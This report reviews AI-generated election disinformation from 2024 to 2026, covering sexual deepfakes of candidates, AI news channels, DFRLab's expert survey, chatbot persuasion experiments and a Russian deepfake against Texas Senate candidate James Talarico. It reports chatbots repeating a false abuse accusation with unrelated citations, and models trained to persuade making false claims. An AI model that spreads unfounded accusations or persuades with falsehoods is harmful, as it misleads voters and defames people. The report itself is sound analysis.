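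Five of the cases were sexual deepfakes of women running for office. One post with two such images of Tabata Amaral, a candidate for mayor of São Paulo, received 2,200 likes. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024) also found fake nudes of female candidates in several municipalities, though it concluded that deepfakes made by the public had relatively limited impact overall. International IDEA's *AI and information integrity* (2025) found that such content disproportionately targeted female and LGBTQIA+ candidates in Brazil and Mexico.

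A fake nude can humiliate a candidate, take up her campaign's time and discourage other women from standing, even if it changes no votes and every viewer knows it is fake. Brookie judged the Russian operations of 2024 by whether they had changed hearts and minds, a test that would not measure these harms.

### Larger audiences since May 2025

At the end of their study, Chenrose and Rizzuto wrote that it was "not yet clear" how people respond to AI-generated pictures, and that few cases had reached a wide audience. But they feared that the volume of disinformation would outpace efforts to detect it. Several of the lab's later investigations found much larger audiences than the fake portraits had attracted.

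In June 2025, a deepfake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announcing contentious car regulations drew millions of views on TikTok and X. Although the video carried an AI label and fact-checkers debunked it, influential accounts kept repeating its claims after its removal, according to DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025).

A month later, DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) found that the channels' scripts treated Carney less favourably than two conservative politicians. It also raised the possibility that the AI had made up one incident while writing a script, in which case the channel published a falsehood that no person had planned.

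The largest figures come from DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026). The 26 channels it describes mixed real news with invented events, such as the destruction of a Ukrainian port, and had more than 1.8 billion combined lifetime views. One channel accounted for more than half of those views. Some of the accounts were years old and may have changed purpose in 2025, so an unknown share of the views could predate the AI videos.

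The owners of these channels may be motivated more by money than by politics. The lab saw adverts on their videos but could not establish whether the owners received any of the revenue. Commercial motives are clearer in Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026), which tracked 550 accounts that posted AI videos of supposed protests. The videos drew 89 million views, and account owners made money through TikTok's rewards programme or by selling the accounts.

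Moldova provided a rare test of whether AI videos could change behaviour. In early 2026, at least 25 TikTok accounts spread AI-generated scenes of angry crowds and urged Moldovans to protest on March 25. Local influencers shared the call and some videos received hundreds of thousands of views, but nobody protested that day, according to DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026). Police and journalists had exposed the network beforehand, so the campaign might have done better without their warnings.

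An earlier campaign against Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, used AI in posts and portraits. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) counted 212 accounts and at least 16 million views, or roughly 1,900 views per post. In April 2026, the lab found that Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence network, was using more sophisticated AI images against the Tibetan exile elections. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) concluded that the network still got little genuine engagement from Tibetans.

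### Spotting generated images in 2026

Chenrose and Rizzuto recommended a new set of clues for identifying images made by diffusion models: unnaturally smooth skin, studio-like lighting, blurred generic backgrounds, irregular fabric patterns, malformed hands and garbled lettering. Some of these still help. One of the YouTube channels that the lab exposed in March 2026 had nonsensical text in its banner, and at least one had left a chatbot's editing suggestions in its video descriptions.

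These examples show that careless operators still get caught, but not how many careful ones escape, because investigators can list only the fakes they noticed. No one appears to have run a controlled test of the study's clues on 2026 image generators, and the study had already reported that ChatGPT-4o had improved at spelling. Garbled text on a sign is still a good reason to suspect an image, but a lack of visible flaws is no evidence that it is a real photograph.

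Investigators can also look for hidden watermarks and for metadata, the information stored with a file about how it was made. Indicator's *New tools for AI image verification* covers tools for these checks. But taking a screenshot or re-uploading a file can easily remove the metadata, as ISPR's *AI deepfake MCs are fooling millions on TikTok with fake news* (2026) notes. The same article reports that TikTok's automated systems catch 35 to 45 percent of AI content, though it is a repost and gives little support for its figures.

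Franklin and colleagues wrote that GAN portraits had not hindered Meta's investigators, who expose networks mainly by looking at how accounts behave. Realistic faces do not hide duplicated comments or accounts opened minutes apart. But a person who sees a single image in a feed has none of this evidence and must judge the picture or its source.

The worry about volume has more support. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* followed 354 TikTok accounts for a month and collected 43,798 AI-generated items, about four per account per day. Much of this was commercial clickbait rather than political disinformation, but some accounts escaped moderation for months while posting material TikTok prohibits.

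## DFRLab's assessment of AI risks to the 2024 US election

In *Apocalypse later?*, published on October 17, less than three weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, Jackson and Conroy (2024) collected expert opinion for DFRLab on the widespread fear that AI would flood voters with convincing falsehoods. They concluded that the risks were "more akin to a cancer than a heart attack", meaning slow damage to public trust rather than a single fake that decides an election. Dean Jackson was a fellow at the lab and Meghan Conroy was a former fellow. Brookie was not an author.

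### How the lab gathered opinions

The lab began with nine interviews of people in philanthropy, technology, academia, advocacy and political campaigns. It then asked a wider group, in a survey, to rate imagined scenarios by likelihood and potential impact. Many respondents met on January 31, 2024, to discuss the scenarios in focus groups. They spoke under the Chatham House rule, which allows others to quote a remark but not to name the speaker.

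Jackson and Conroy don't give the number of people who answered the survey, so "most" respondents could mean six people or sixty. Readers also can't check whether an anonymous remark about hacking came from a security specialist or a fundraiser. Above all, the ratings are opinions about events that had not happened, and show what informed people feared in early 2024. Jackson and Conroy had almost nine months of further news to draw on before they published.

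### What the experts expected

DFRLab rated no scenario as both highly likely and highly damaging. It rated three as likely but only moderately dangerous: AI-written "pink slime" (mass-produced clickbait that poses as news), a deepfake released shortly before the vote, and fabricated evidence of election fraud.

Most respondents thought that AI-made falsehoods were likely to contribute to election violence, and Jackson and Conroy wrote that the impact of such violence could be catastrophic. That sounds both highly likely and highly damaging, which is hard to reconcile with the summary above. The overall ratings also drew on interviews, focus groups and published research, which may have lowered the likelihood rating, but Jackson and Conroy don't explain the difference. The calm transfer of power that followed doesn't prove that the risk was low, but it counts against the respondents' confidence.

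Many of the experts doubted that more content would persuade more people. Campaigns had done well with mass text messages in 2020, but by 2024 voters treated them as spam. Most people hang up on automated calls. "Unless AI can pretend to be your brother, the call doesn't matter," one interviewee said. Others pointed out that people mostly like and share messages they already agree with. A crudely edited video that made Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, seem drunk had spread widely without AI.

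The dissenters had several good arguments. A close election can be decided by "a stadium full of people", as one of them put it, so a small effect in the right place could change the result. Rumours also travel faster than careful reporting during an emergency, and a false story could do serious harm by provoking only a few armed militia members. Local races have fewer journalists to debunk a fake, and officials may be slow to notice messages in minority languages.

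The experts disagreed most plainly about messages designed to stop people from voting. One thought AI would make them "one hundred times more believable". Another replied, in effect, that a hundred office workers in Russia or China could write them without AI. They disagreed partly about whether such operations are held back by poor writing or by a shortage of readers.

One interviewee thought the growing possibility of cyberattacks received too little attention. If hackers overwhelmed a voter registration website, voters might wrongly assume that they had also tampered with the voting machines. There was near consensus among respondents that a successful attack on election infrastructure could badly damage confidence even if every vote was counted correctly.

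### Fakes that deceive and truths that people deny

Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Biden won the primary, but his win doesn't show how many people the calls kept away. Although there was no special AI law, investigators pursued the case under older laws against using robocalls to suppress votes.

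A similar case occurred during Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. In a fake audio recording, a candidate seemed to discuss election fraud and plan to raise the price of beer. Meta's rules on synthetic media covered only video at the time, so the audio did not violate them. The candidate's party lost, though the recording may not have been the reason. Jackson and Conroy nevertheless thought audio might be more dangerous than video, because it is easier to make and harder to detect.

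People can also dismiss real images as fake, because their audience knows that AI could have made them. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had "A.I.'d" a photograph of a rally crowd waiting beside her plane. Thousands of people were there, and journalists had taken their own pictures. Some of Trump's supporters noticed that the side of the plane did not reflect the crowd, but it was at the wrong angle to do so.

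This is the logic of the liar's dividend, although Jackson and Conroy considered Trump's claim "subtly different" because he was denying his opponent's popularity rather than escaping blame for something he had done. It is unclear whether Trump gained anything from a claim that so many witnesses could contradict. A private recording with no witnesses would be easier to deny. In Argentina's 2023 election, candidates called authentic videos deepfakes and presented deepfakes as authentic.

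Better detection would help with the robocall and the Slovak audio, but might do little about false denials, because someone who distrusts journalists' photographs is unlikely to trust their detection software. Some participants described the tools available in early 2024 as "less accurate than a coin flip", and worried that a platform would remove a genuine recording by mistake and its critics would turn the error into a scandal.

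### Trust, and the harm that warnings can do

The experts agreed most widely about declining trust in news, media and institutions. One participant suggested that large parts of the public may stop trying to work out the truth if it takes too much effort. They would then be harder to fool with a fake but also harder to convince with real evidence of wrongdoing.

This prediction is difficult to test. American trust in government and the media was falling long before ChatGPT, as Jackson and Conroy acknowledge, and a further fall would have many possible causes.

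Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned that giving the impression that deepfakes will inevitably succeed "may undermine trust in democratic systems". Jackson and Conroy therefore recommended teaching people to check claims against other sources instead of telling them to fear a wave of undetectable fakes. They also proposed a verification standard for messages from election boards, which would be simpler than labelling every AI-generated image on the internet.

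Alarming headlines continued after 2024. A month before the 2026 midterms, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) analyzed the growing danger. Such a warning can be reasonable and still have the side effect Goldstein described.

### The case that AI's effect is small

Simon and Altay share the concern about alarm but are more sceptical about AI's influence on votes. They argue mainly that persuading large numbers of people is hard with any tool. Voters already have party loyalties, group identities and personal experience, so a new message usually shifts their views only slightly and briefly. AI makes messages cheaper, but American campaigns already had plenty. They spent $1.35 billion on online adverts with Google and Meta alone during the 2024 presidential election.

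The field experiments they cite are strong evidence. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and estimated an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Their nine new experiments also showed an average effect of zero. Another team ran an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters and found only small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no change in turnout or in views of the candidates.

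Simon and Altay also argue that politicians who lie and break norms matter much more than AI, and that focusing too much on deepfakes distracts from threats such as disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials.

The best reply is that this evidence mostly concerns adverts and brief contact from campaigns, whereas a chatbot can argue with each voter individually. Jackson and Conroy had little evidence on this. They cited a study in which headlines written by GPT-3, a 2020 model, performed slightly worse than human ones until people edited them.

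Much larger experiments have since replaced it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Conversations changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a single written message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Training the models to persuade added much more but made their claims less accurate. The most effective models persuaded people by putting a lot of information in their answers, some of it false.

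In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of preference, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposition voters were around ten points. Most voters would have started far from the middle of the scale, so a four-point shift doesn't mean that four percent of them changed their vote. But the researchers found larger effects than video adverts typically have.

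These results suggest that AI can persuade people, but they don't show that it can easily find an audience, because the participants had already agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, against about $100 with ordinary campaigning, but they judged ordinary campaigning much easier to expand. Kalla also worked on the field experiments that found an average effect of zero, so he does not seem inclined to exaggerate the risk.

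Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. People asked for facts, such as the date of the vote, much more often than for advice on whom to support. Eight percent is still about 20 million people, and the survey doesn't count everyone who reads an AI summary above their search results without thinking of it as a chatbot.

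### The Talarico video

On October 20, 2026, two weeks before the midterms, an X account posted two videos of a man who called himself Zyon Lewis. He accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexually assaulting him in 2012, when Talarico was his teacher. Early voting had begun the day before.

The real Zyon Lewis had been Talarico's pupil. He told a fact-checker the next day that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). He suspected that someone had taken pictures from his Facebook account. A detection tool rated the videos more than 99 percent likely to be AI-generated, but his denial is better evidence because such tools can be wrong.

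YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports that Graphika, Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue attributed the videos to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that spread a similar lie about Tim Walz in 2024. The videos resembled the late deepfake that DFRLab's experts had rated likely. The experts had expected national media to quickly debunk a fake of a famous candidate, but Storm-1516 faked a private citizen, whose voice and face few viewers would know and who could have taken days to find.

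The videos had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours, which the Council on Foreign Relations misreported as more than 850,000 people. Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, gives a later total of 1.3 million views, though he writes a partisan newsletter and doesn't explain the count. Texas has around 18 million registered voters, so even if each view had come from a different Texan voter, the videos would have reached about 7 percent of them. The real share was probably much smaller, since X has users all over the world.

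Voters could also encounter the story through chatbots. Almost a day after the videos appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when the monitoring company NewsGuard asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's AI Overview, which appears above search results, also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to a "data void", a period in which a new claim is online but reliable reporting about it is not. On October 21, Lead Stories searched for coverage by established news outlets and found none.

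Brandt argues that AI has become a way of distributing propaganda as well as making it. This is a serious answer to Simon and Altay's point that reaching an audience is difficult, because the operator doesn't have to attract anyone to the chatbot. But a person would ask NewsGuard's question only after hearing the rumour, so the chatbots were more likely to confirm the story for people who already knew about it than to introduce it to others. Confirmation could still matter, because a sceptical voter who tried to check the video would have found apparent support. Nobody outside Google and Microsoft knows how many voters did this.

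The problem seems worst with breaking news. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time, although accuracy was lower in Spanish. Officials publish that information months ahead, but no official page could have refuted an invented accusation on the morning it appeared. Users also could not rely on a chatbot to examine the video itself. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, could not identify AI-generated media, even when they had made it themselves.

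Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*. The video may still have lost him some votes, or gained him a few from people angry about Russian interference. No one appears to have published a comparison of voters who saw it with similar voters who did not. The timing probably limited the damage, because the fact-checks came out with almost two weeks of voting left. If Storm-1516 had waited until the last weekend, there would have been less time for a rebuttal, but also less time for the video to spread and fewer people still to vote.

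### AI adverts and fraud rumours in the midterms

Americans published fakes of Talarico more openly than the Russians did. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advert that the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released in March, in which an AI-generated Talarico speaks to the camera. PolitiFact found that Citizens for Sanity, a political group, later posted six adverts that used AI to mock him. One showed him as a dishevelled street preacher.

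Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, and about 90 percent of the adverts came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, which implies a 2024 total of about $60,000 at most. Because that total was so small, the multiple is a poor measure of how much more AI material voters saw.

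Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, treats the party's AI-generated adverts as a failure, and Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use them. That finding fits decades of research on political advertising, but the election result is poor evidence for it, because the party might have done worse without the adverts. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reports that consumers tended to prefer adverts made by people, which hints that AI adverts are less effective, although people can like an advert without being persuaded by it.

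Fraud rumours were plentiful, as DFRLab's experts had expected in 2024, but the prominent ones did not depend on AI fabrications. Open Measures' *After the Vote* (2026) describes thousands of accounts that gave misleading explanations of real events, first power cuts and faulty machines at polling places, and then vote totals that they called statistically implausible. The rumours faded after Trump said that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later cast doubt on the election's honesty, but his posts did not widely revive the rumours or lead to street protests.

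This sequence favours Simon and Altay's view that political leaders matter more than AI. It also shows how much the calm depended on Trump's choice. In 2020, he refused to accept defeat, and fraud claims that did not rely on generative AI ended in an attack on the Capitol.

Election officials now have less help in answering such claims. Jackson and Conroy wanted the government and the media to share the work of explaining how elections are kept secure. But in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said CISA had stopped much of the training and free support it once gave election offices. He said many officials would now refuse the help if it returned because they no longer trust the federal government.
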